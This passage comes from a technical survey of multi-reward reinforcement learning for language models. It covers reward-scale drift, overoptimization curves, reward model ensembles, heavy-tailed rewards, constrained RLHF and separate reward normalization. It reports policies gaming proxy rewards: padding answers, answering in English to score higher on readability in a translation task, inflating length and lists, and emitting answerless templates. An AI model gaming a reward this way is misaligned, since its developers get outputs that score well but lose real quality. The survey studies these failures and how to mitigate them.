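| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 3.30 | −0.33 |

When one answer in ten is padded, the update favours outputs that do badly on accuracy. The spread of the thoroughness scores more than tripled because the policy began producing outputs for which that reward's scores are meaningless. This is drift in the sense defined earlier, since the scoring function hasn't changed. The previous section argued that frozen statistics preserve the designer's exchange rate, but that doesn't help here because a point of thoroughness at 1,350 words no longer reflects anything the judges wanted.

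### From rising scores to falling quality

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy moves into this region. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with two methods, PPO with no KL penalty and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

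The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the initial policy. Taken at face value, it puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has the gold score back at its starting level by 2.7 times that distance.

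Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. This finding may depend on the training settings.

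They consider several explanations for the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, and the gold score is Gaussian too, each extra point of proxy score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. This is regressional Goodhart, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It makes the proxy overstate progress but can never make the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which the outputs leave the reward model's training distribution and the link between proxy and gold weakens. That is their interpretation of the curves; they did not test it separately.

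These experiments report average scores but not spreads, so they don't directly show that reward scales drift. The average proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The mean of a Gaussian reward also grows in proportion to $d$ under exponential tilting, rising by $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, while its spread stays constant. The comparison is only approximate, because PPO training moves much further in KL than tilting would for the same reward. Still, a reward can be badly overoptimized without its effective weight changing.

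The experiments also used one reward at a time. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies only after training, so that they could compare them. They argued that the scale had probably not affected the runs, because multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the Adam optimizer's updates. But when rewards are summed, Adam doesn't cancel a constant factor that applies to only one of them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with a different kind of reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. A small language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria that the answer met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from a different company graded answers to questions outside the training set.

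For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge might make errors that change with the policy's style. To reduce the problem, they leave out a random subset of criteria at each step, using the same subset for all answers to a prompt. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score late in training on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%.

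The reward in these runs was a fraction of criteria, which can't exceed 1, so no score could grow without bound. The rewards must also have had little room to vary by the end. On the medical training questions, the reward averaged 98% late in training, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean has a standard deviation of at most 0.14. Quality fell while the reward's scale was small, so overoptimization doesn't require a growing scale, and a team that watches only effective weights could miss it.

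### How far reward models disagree

Reward models can give very different ranges of scores even before any policy training. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from the same 1.4-billion-parameter base on several preference datasets and had each score the same data. The average and variance of the score gap between preferred and rejected answers differed clearly from model to model.

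Zeng and colleagues describe a tendency of ordinary reward models to give extreme scores, which they call over-rewarding, and trace it to the training loss. They treat the reward as the sum of a part that people generally share and a part that reflects one dataset's quirks. A wider gap in total reward between the preferred and rejected responses lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so training enlarges the quirks along with the shared part. (They call the quirks "reward drift", which differs from the change in spread discussed here.) They measured this on preference datasets, so their result concerns rewards whose spreads differ from the start. It doesn't show how high the scores go once a policy has trained against them. But if a policy ends up exploiting the quirks, enlarging them makes the problem worse during policy training.

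Training several reward models on the same comparisons shows how little the data determines their scores elsewhere. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy with five more seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. On held-out data from the training distribution, the reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretrained copies each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on helpful dialogue.

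Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about which outputs were better. As a summarization policy trained against one of the models, the average correlation between the models' rankings of its outputs fell, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. Rankings do not reflect the size of the scores, so this result does not show whether any of the models had begun to give extreme scores.

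In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds and measured the variance of the five scores for the same output. This variance depends on the size of the scores, and it rose almost threefold when a policy trained on their average. With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately flipped, the variance started much higher and grew by about 2.5 times. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward limited the growth with flipped labels to about 20%.

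Tripling the variance multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7, so the five scores for one output spread apart by about that factor. This is closer to the drift in question than a rank correlation is, but it measures disagreement between models, not the spread of one model's scores across outputs. Either can change without the other. Five models that all scored the padded answer 12 would show no disagreement, even though that answer would dominate any sum.

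Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of answers were lists for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble as a whole. Summaries doubled in length. Because every member gave these features higher scores, averaging the scores didn't remove the error. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Rewards for different qualities might also share errors if they start from the same pretrained model, and their sum would then count one error several times.

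The two studies disagree about how much ensembles help. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization in PPO by combining a cautious ensemble score with a KL coefficient of 0.01, whereas a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2 and lost performance. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data instead of a gold model's labels, still saw quality fall in some runs. The cautious score also depends on the scale of the rewards because it subtracts a variance penalty from the average. Doubling every reward doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so a penalty coefficient that suits one reward model can be far too strong for another.

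### Heavy tails

How badly a single reward can dominate depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Kwa and colleagues studied this by writing the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary. Optimizing a sum of rewards with such errors would therefore tend to favor outputs that a single reward had greatly overrated.

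Their main theorem shows that a KL penalty gives no protection in this case. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the initial policy's outputs, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the budget. That policy behaves almost exactly like the initial one, but very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score.

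For example, suppose the chance of scoring above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for scores of 1 or more. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Its true quality is almost unchanged if the high scores come only from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Tilting such a distribution by any positive amount, as in the previous section, makes its normalizing constant infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

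When the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and a small divergence permits only a small gain. If the error and the true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and the true quality has no maximum, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This second result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate.

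They then checked two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, since one of several tests gave weak evidence of a heavy tail. A search for the token sequence that Starling scores highest reached only 2.2. That sequence was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

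This is fairly good evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. But both models date from 2023 or earlier, and neither test used outputs from a policy trained against the reward model, which is where the padded answers would appear. Light tails are also a weaker safeguard for a sum of rewards than for a single reward. The exponential distribution in the earlier table is light-tailed, and its effective weight still rose fivefold. Kwa and colleagues mention that a bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

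### When developers retrain the reward model

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model on them gives the padded answer a real verdict. Judges who see it can reject it, and its score might fall from 12 to −1. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the final gold score is

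$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The gain over a single stage is $\beta d \log k$. The formula implies that both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs grow in proportion to $k$. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down when the stages become short enough. Retraining does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from plain noise, which is in $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues did not run the iterated version, so the estimate depends on assumptions they left for others to test.

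Retraining a reward model can also change the scale of its scores. If the new scores are twice as spread out and the engineers keep the old divisor, the model's effective weight doubles between one update and the next, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Ziegler and colleagues renormalized each new version on a fixed language model's outputs, but this doesn't equalize the spreads over the current policy's outputs, where the old and new versions differ most. The thoroughness reward could therefore lose most of its effective weight when retraining stops the padded answers from scoring 12. This would be an improvement, but a developer who saw only the logs might find it hard to distinguish from a change of unit.

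### Stopping each reward before it misleads

If every reward is useful only up to some level, training can aim for that level and no higher. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this level the proxy point, beyond which further increases in the reward are associated with lower quality.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which automatically scores how closely a reply's wording matches the human reply. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the reply the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They measured quality as the average of six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for the variety and length of the text. When they trained on either reward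 alone with no KL penalty, quality rose and then fell.

Correlation between the rewards shifted the points at which each one stopped tracking quality. Moskovitz and colleagues pooled the data from all the runs, fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together, and found that its highest point differed from the pair of points found separately. Training toward the joint targets also gave better quality than training toward the separate ones. This makes sense if a policy that improves on METEOR also gets somewhat better at matching intent, because the point at which one reward stops tracking quality then depends on how the policy scores on the other. The main runs used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

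To hold rewards at these targets, they replaced fixed weights with Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts as it goes. The general problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the policy's average on reward $i$, $\theta_i$ is the target, and $v_0$ is the quantity to maximize once the targets are met. While $v_i$ is below its target, $\mu_i$ rises and the reward gets more weight. Above the target, $\mu_i$ falls. Their two most successful versions take closeness to the initial policy as $v_0$. They squash the multipliers with a sigmoid, which keeps the weights between 0 and 1, or with a tanh function, which allows weights from −1 to 1 and so lets training push a reward back down.

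| Method | What it optimizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Small weighted squared distances from the targets | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum, with each reward at or below its target and a KL limit | Stayed below the targets, but training was unstable and quality lower |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy, with each reward at or above its target | Nearly the best; intent overshot its target |
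| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy, with each reward equal to its target | Best by a small margin at the end |

The comparison was reasonably fair because PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and finding the proxy points had also taken ten runs. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but reduced final quality, while setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained quality better than PPO, although one of its three runs became unstable. They also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run by checking quality occasionally, which saved a good deal of computation.

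This approach is attractive for drifting scales because each multiplier adjusts to a reward's average instead of being a weight fixed in advance. If a reward's spread doubles, its influence on the policy doubles, its average reaches the target sooner, and its multiplier falls. In the padding example, with a thoroughness target of 1.5, the multiplier would turn negative once padded answers had raised the average above the target. However, an average can hide a problem, since a policy that scores 12 on one answer in eight and 0 on the rest also averages 1.5.

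The evidence has other limits. Both rewards have a maximum of 1, so neither could grow without bound as the output of a linear layer can. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the quality metrics so that overoptimization would appear, so the experiment can't show how common proxy points are. It also used no human ratings. Their method also beat PPO in a test with three rewards, but the third reward was BLEU, one of the six metrics in the quality score.

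*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method as a baseline with a language-model reward and found the proxy point by comparison with a gold model. It replaced the tanh function with plain limits at −1 and 1, because tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its target. The experiment used only one reward model, so it doesn't show whether the method keeps several learned rewards in balance.

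The usual guarantees for learned multipliers apply to the average over all the policies produced during training, but developers release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update rule with a guarantee for that last policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average safety cost exceeds its limit, so developers again need to know the unit of the cost.

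The targets are in reward units too. In an experiment on a safety dataset, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximizes a learned safety score while requiring an average of at least −0.6473 on a learned helpfulness score. The initial policy averaged −0.8867 and the trained one −0.6479, just short of the limit. A retrained helpfulness model that scored every response one point higher would fit the preference data equally well, but the initial policy would then average 0.1133 and satisfy the constraint before any training.

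## What evidence shows one objective being exploited through its scale?

Several published training runs show a policy optimizing the reward with the widest spread while another reward stagnates or falls. In most of these runs the spreads were unequal from the start, so they are good evidence of what a scale mismatch can do but weak evidence about mismatches that develop during training. Other causes can also produce similar learning curves.

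### Four causes with the same symptom

Suppose a policy trains on the sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward, and readability rises while accuracy falls. The readability scores may have had a wider spread from the start, or the two spreads may have matched at first and drifted apart as the policy changed. The cause could also be noise. If the readability scores vary mostly at random, regardless of which outputs are better, they can hide differences in accuracy, and the policy learns accuracy slowly or not at all. Readability may also be easier to improve. Almost any language model can write shorter sentences, but a small one may be unable to translate much more accurately than it already does.

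Logs and reruns can tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Ratio of the spreads | Effect of frozen initial statistics | Effect of updated statistics | Effect of more samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spread from the start | Unequal at the first step | Corrects it | Corrects it | No help |
| Spread that changed in training | Equal at first, unequal later | No help | Corrects it | No help |
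| Noise | Often unequal | Helps if noise widened the spread | Helps if noise widened the spread | Helps |
| Easier objective | Can stay equal | No help | No help | No help |

More samples give the optimizer a more accurate estimate of which outputs raise the summed reward, which recovers a signal hidden by noise. But if the sum favours readability, a better estimate makes the policy pursue readability more reliably. To identify an easier objective, engineers can train on each reward alone and compare how far each one rises, in units of its initial standard deviation. Several causes can operate in the same run, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

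### English answers to a Japanese translation task

The clearest published case is the main experiment of Ichihara and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Sarashina (a Japanese model), each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They scored accuracy with BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings of translations, and readability with jReadability, a formula rather than a learned model.

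The paper introducing MO-GRPO compared it with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of its base model on accuracy and readability.

| Model | Method | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Base | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
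| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | Base | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | Base | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With GRPO, readability scores rose and accuracy fell for all three models. In an extreme case, Llama was asked to translate into Japanese a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, and it answered with a simpler sentence in English. The formula gave this answer 0.99 for readability, presumably because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and BLEURT still gave it 0.57. The model trained with MO-GRPO answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

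Neglecting a reward didn't ruin the result for the other two models, Sarashina and Qwen. Sarashina's BLEURT score fell almost as much as Llama's, yet the judge preferred its GRPO translations to the base model's about two-thirds of the time, presumably because they were still in Japanese and easier to read. Separate normalization did better than GRPO for every model, but for Sarashina and Qwen, GRPO already beat the base model.

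Ichihara and colleagues logged the standard deviations of the readability and BLEURT scores while training Sarashina with GRPO, and readability had the larger one throughout. On Sarashina's test translations, the readability scores were 2.2 to 3.0 times as spread out as the BLEURT scores, depending on the type of text. The mismatch therefore existed from the start, and they draw no conclusion about whether it widened.

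Two further results help to rule out other causes. Increasing the number of outputs per prompt for Sarashina from two to six made GRPO's imbalance worse, raising readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowering BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed. If noise had been hiding the accuracy signal, more samples should have helped. Training Sarashina on BLEURT alone reached 0.70, compared with 0.62 under GRPO on the sum, so accuracy was learnable. Readability may still have been the easier objective. Under GRPO it rose by about 0.8 of its standard deviation on social-media posts, while BLEURT rose by only about half of its own, even when it was the only objective.

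For Llama on social-media posts, the standard deviations were 0.093 for BLEURT, which rewards accuracy, and 0.225 for readability. If the two rewards were uncorrelated, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their sum would give them effective weights of 0.38 and 0.92. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately, which gives both a weight of 1. This would make the pull toward accuracy about 2.6 times as strong and barely change the pull toward readability.

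However, the English answer would still outscore the Japanese one if each reward were rescaled by its spread. Its readability score is 0.59 higher and its BLEURT score 0.12 lower, a ratio of almost 5 to 1, while Llama's readability scores were at most 3.4 times as spread out as its BLEURT scores. Separate normalization seems to have kept the policy from moving toward such answers. The policy might still have moved toward them in a longer run, or if the model had written them more often.

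Dr. GRPO's results need a different explanation, because skipping the final division leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged. Skipping it changes their combined strength relative to the KL penalty, which had the same coefficient in every run. The summed scores for Llama had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on social-media posts, so GRPO's division multiplied them by at least four. Dr. GRPO may have exploited readability less because the KL penalty was relatively stronger and the policy moved less. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but its Chinese results are consistent with it.

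Model size mattered less than the choice of model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama started with a readability of 0.89 and a BLEURT of 0.59, almost the same scores as the smaller Llama had after GRPO, so it may often have failed to answer in Japanese even before training. GRPO then raised its readability to 0.92 and lowered its BLEURT to 0.57. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained readability under GRPO without losing any BLEURT.

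### A wider mismatch in Chinese, and a patch

For English-to-Chinese translation, TRank, a trained network that rates text difficulty, replaced the Japanese formula. Its sign was flipped so that easier text received a higher reward. Both rewards therefore came from learned models, although neither was trained on preferences between chatbot answers. The mismatch in scale was also much larger. For the types of text with reported figures, Llama's TRank scores were 11 to 24 times as spread out as its BLEURT scores, so BLEURT had almost no effect on the sum.

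Llama exploited TRank by not writing Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues then patched the reward by giving a difficulty score of 10, far above the usual range, to any output that an automatic detector didn't recognize as Chinese.

| Method (Llama) | Non-Chinese outputs | Win rate | Non-Chinese outputs, patched reward | Win rate, patched reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
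| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO did at least as badly as GRPO here. That fits the KL explanation, because TRank's standard deviation is already around 1, so dividing by it changes little.

The patch made the scale mismatch worse. If one initial output in seven scores 10 and the others average −2.4, the standard deviation of the readability reward rises from about 1 to more than 4. Yet GRPO's win rate more than doubled. A wide spread gives a reward influence, but the harm came from rewarding English. Once TRank stopped doing so, letting it dominate did little damage, and BLEURT rose slightly above the base model's score.

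Qwen's TRank scores were 12 to 23 times as spread out as its BLEURT scores, nearly the same ratio as Llama's. Its GRPO translations still beat the base model's 53.9% of the time, compared with 62.4% for Dr. GRPO and 68.1% for MO-GRPO. The ratio alone therefore can't explain why the two models had different outcomes. Llama already wrote non-Chinese outputs before training, so GRPO could exploit the flaw in TRank within the first few batches and make those outputs more common.

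The patched reward probably also drifted. As non-Chinese outputs fell from 14.7% to 1.2%, the penalty's contribution to the spread would have shrunk from about 4.4 to 1.3. That would be a large change in one reward's influence, though nobody logged it and there was no visible harm.

### A reward model against a length formula

Only one of the experiments used a reward model trained on preferences. It combined RM-Mistral-7B, which tends to give longer answers higher scores, with a formula that scores answers by length. An answer within 10% of the reference length scores 1, and the score falls as the difference in length grows. For example, an answer 2.6 times as long as the reference scores 0.42.

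| Model | Method | RM-Mistral | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Base | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | Base | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the reward model's score, but the length score fell. Ichihara and colleagues argue that when two rewards oppose each other and both matter, the best policy stays close to the base model, as MO-GRPO's did. But a run that had learned nothing would give the same numbers. They report no independent judgement of the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the gain on the reward model was worth the extra length. It does show that the choice of normalization can determine which of two conflicting rewards improves, even when one is a learned reward model.

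### When noise hides a signal

They also ran a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed true value $\mu$, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The policy sees three noisy rewards:

- $R_1$ is $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- $R_2$ is $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of $R_1$.
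- $R_3$ is $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned $R_2$ and $R_3$ slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

This looks like the translation result, but here GRPO did badly because the noise in $R_1$ hid the information in the other two rewards. An arm's average rewards are $\mu$, $0.9\mu$ and $\mu$, so the same arm is best on all three, and no policy can do better on $R_1$ by sacrificing the others.

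If the policy samples all arms equally, raising an arm's true value by 1 raises the plain sum by 2.9, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 9.1. With separate normalization and large groups, the increase is about 1.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. The signal is then seven times as strong relative to the noise, so distinguishing two arms equally well takes about a fiftieth as many samples.

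The bandit experiment therefore supports normalizing rewards separately only when noise causes the largest spread. Reward models usually don't have this kind of noise, because they give the same output the same score every time. Their scores can still vary with qualities that don't matter, which can slow learning in a similar way, but more samples won't average out a consistent preference for long answers. The experiment also provides no evidence of drift, because its three rewards are formulas designed to have unequal spreads.

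### Measuring each reward's share of the gradient

*Two is better than one*, which combines a voting reward with a certainty reward, measured how strongly each one pushed the policy during training. For one comparison, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice on math problems. One run normalized each reward separately, and the other added the raw scores and normalized the sum. They kept the prompts, optimizer, seeds and all other settings the same.

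They split the training loss into a voting part and a certainty part, one for each reward, and recorded the size of each part's gradient with respect to the output tokens' log-probabilities at every step. Stopping at the log-probabilities avoids a separate backward pass through the whole network for each reward. Both gradients would pass through the same network to reach the parameters, so the ratio of their sizes should be roughly the same there.

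When the raw scores were added before normalization, the certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the voting gradient throughout training. When the scores were normalized separately, the two gradients were similar in size, with the voting gradient slightly larger. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, peaked at 69.4% with raw addition and fell to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

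Since the same factors multiply both rewards at each token, the ratio of the gradients is close to the ratio of the effective weights. The diagnostic therefore measures influence well, but it does not independently test the theory that unequal spreads cause unequal influence. The ratio was already large early in training and stayed within a factor of about two, which suggests the mismatch was there from the start.

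Other runs in the paper collapsed when one reward took over completely. Trained on certainty alone, the model learned to write a short template that announced a step-by-step solution and never reached an answer, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.9% to zero by step 200. With voting alone, accuracy fell to zero by step 140. Normalizing the rewards separately to give them equal influence delays this kind of failure but doesn't remove the incentive behind it. Without an extra penalty on the small share of tokens that drive the loss of diversity, accuracy in a run with balanced rewards still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

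Neither reward came from a learned reward model. The certainty reward isn't a fixed function, because it depends on the current policy. The same output can receive a different certainty score at step 200 than at step 20, so a change in the spread of these scores would not be drift in the sense used here. Each training curve also shows a single run that was not repeated with other seeds.

### A preference model and a checklist

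*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined two rewards for image generation. The first, PickScore, is a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 500,000 human choices between images, and in practice it mostly reflects how attractive an image is. For the second, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, 18.5 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for the generated image. The reward is the fraction answered yes, and a question counts as no if it depends on an object missing from the image.

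The two qualities conflict. When Ban and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone, the checklist score fell by 1.1%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with separate normalization raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Ban and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate normalization to the different scales of the two rewards, which they say make a plain weighted sum hard to tune.

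Those runs show that using two rewards beats using one, but they don't test the plain sum. A direct comparison on another image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, gives much weaker support. An AI judge preferred the images from separate normalization 51.3% of the time. In separate verdicts extracted from the judge's written reasoning, the plain sum won on faithfulness to the prompt by 57.2% to 42.8%, and separate normalization had a slight lead only on appearance, at 51.4%. The faithfulness figures are rough because the keyword search used to extract them failed on 30 to 40% of the judgements.

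The results suggest that the checklist had at least as much influence in the plain sum as it did after normalization. If PickScore had outweighed the checklist in the plain sum, the plain sum should have done worse on faithfulness, and it didn't. Ban and colleagues don't report the standard deviations needed to confirm this. Unlike most of this evidence, the study uses a real learned reward model, but it doesn't establish that either reward dominated through its scale.

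A third version of the training run had an unintended scale mismatch because it normalized each checklist question separately and then summed the results. For a prompt with 18 questions, the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.2 if the answers are uncorrelated and 18 if they always agree, whereas PickScore's normalized score has a standard deviation of 1. The checklist's weight therefore depends on how many questions a prompt produces. This version beat the main one on faithfulness by the same 57.2% to 42.8%, but lost to it overall. Here the policy did shift toward the reward with the larger spread, and the mismatch again existed from the first step.

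Balancing the scales also did not make up for a poor set of rewards. Training on a weighted sum of PickScore and three other preference models, with weights chosen to balance their scales, produced images that the judge preferred to the untrained model's only 38.2% of the time. Ban and colleagues attribute this to all four models' shared bias toward attractive images. A developer looking only at the learning curves could mistake this for one reward dominating the rest.

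### Runs that record spread over time

Few papers publish the logs needed to show reward spreads changing during training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones, and the other was 1 if the output had the right format and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off by about step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero for most of that time before it began to climb.

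They logged each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), after shifting rewards that can be negative. It fell almost to zero for correctness early in training but stayed much higher for format. The shifted correctness reward can't exceed about 6, so its standard deviation must have become small too. This is the best published evidence that the relative spreads of two rewards can change a great deal within a single run.

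The coefficient is a poor guide to the format reward's influence, though. For a pass/fail reward it depends only on the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The coefficient falls throughout training, even while the standard deviation is rising. A high coefficient early in training mostly means that few outputs pass. A developer needs the standard deviation itself to compute effective weights.

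The shift also did little visible harm. He and colleagues argue that leftover variation in a reward the policy has already mastered interferes with learning the other one. Their remedy gives more weight to rewards with a high coefficient of variation. Adding this to GRPO raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion one. Both rewards are rules that check the output, so the study can show that spreads change, but not that learned reward models behave the same way. The policy learned one task before the other and did not reach a high score on either reward by an unintended route.

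*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact model to judge other models' outputs, describes the same kind of saturation. Once all sampled outputs score alike on one reward, that reward stops contributing to the advantage, and a fixed weighting can't shift its weight to the rewards that still vary across outputs.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the case of learned rewards. Their preference model compares two answers along three learned dimensions instead of using a single score. The dimensions seem to correspond roughly to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. During training, they compute each dimension's share of the total variance and use the KL divergence to measure how far the three shares have moved from their starting values. If the shares start at one third each and become 80%, 10% and 10%, the measure rises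 from 0 to 0.46.

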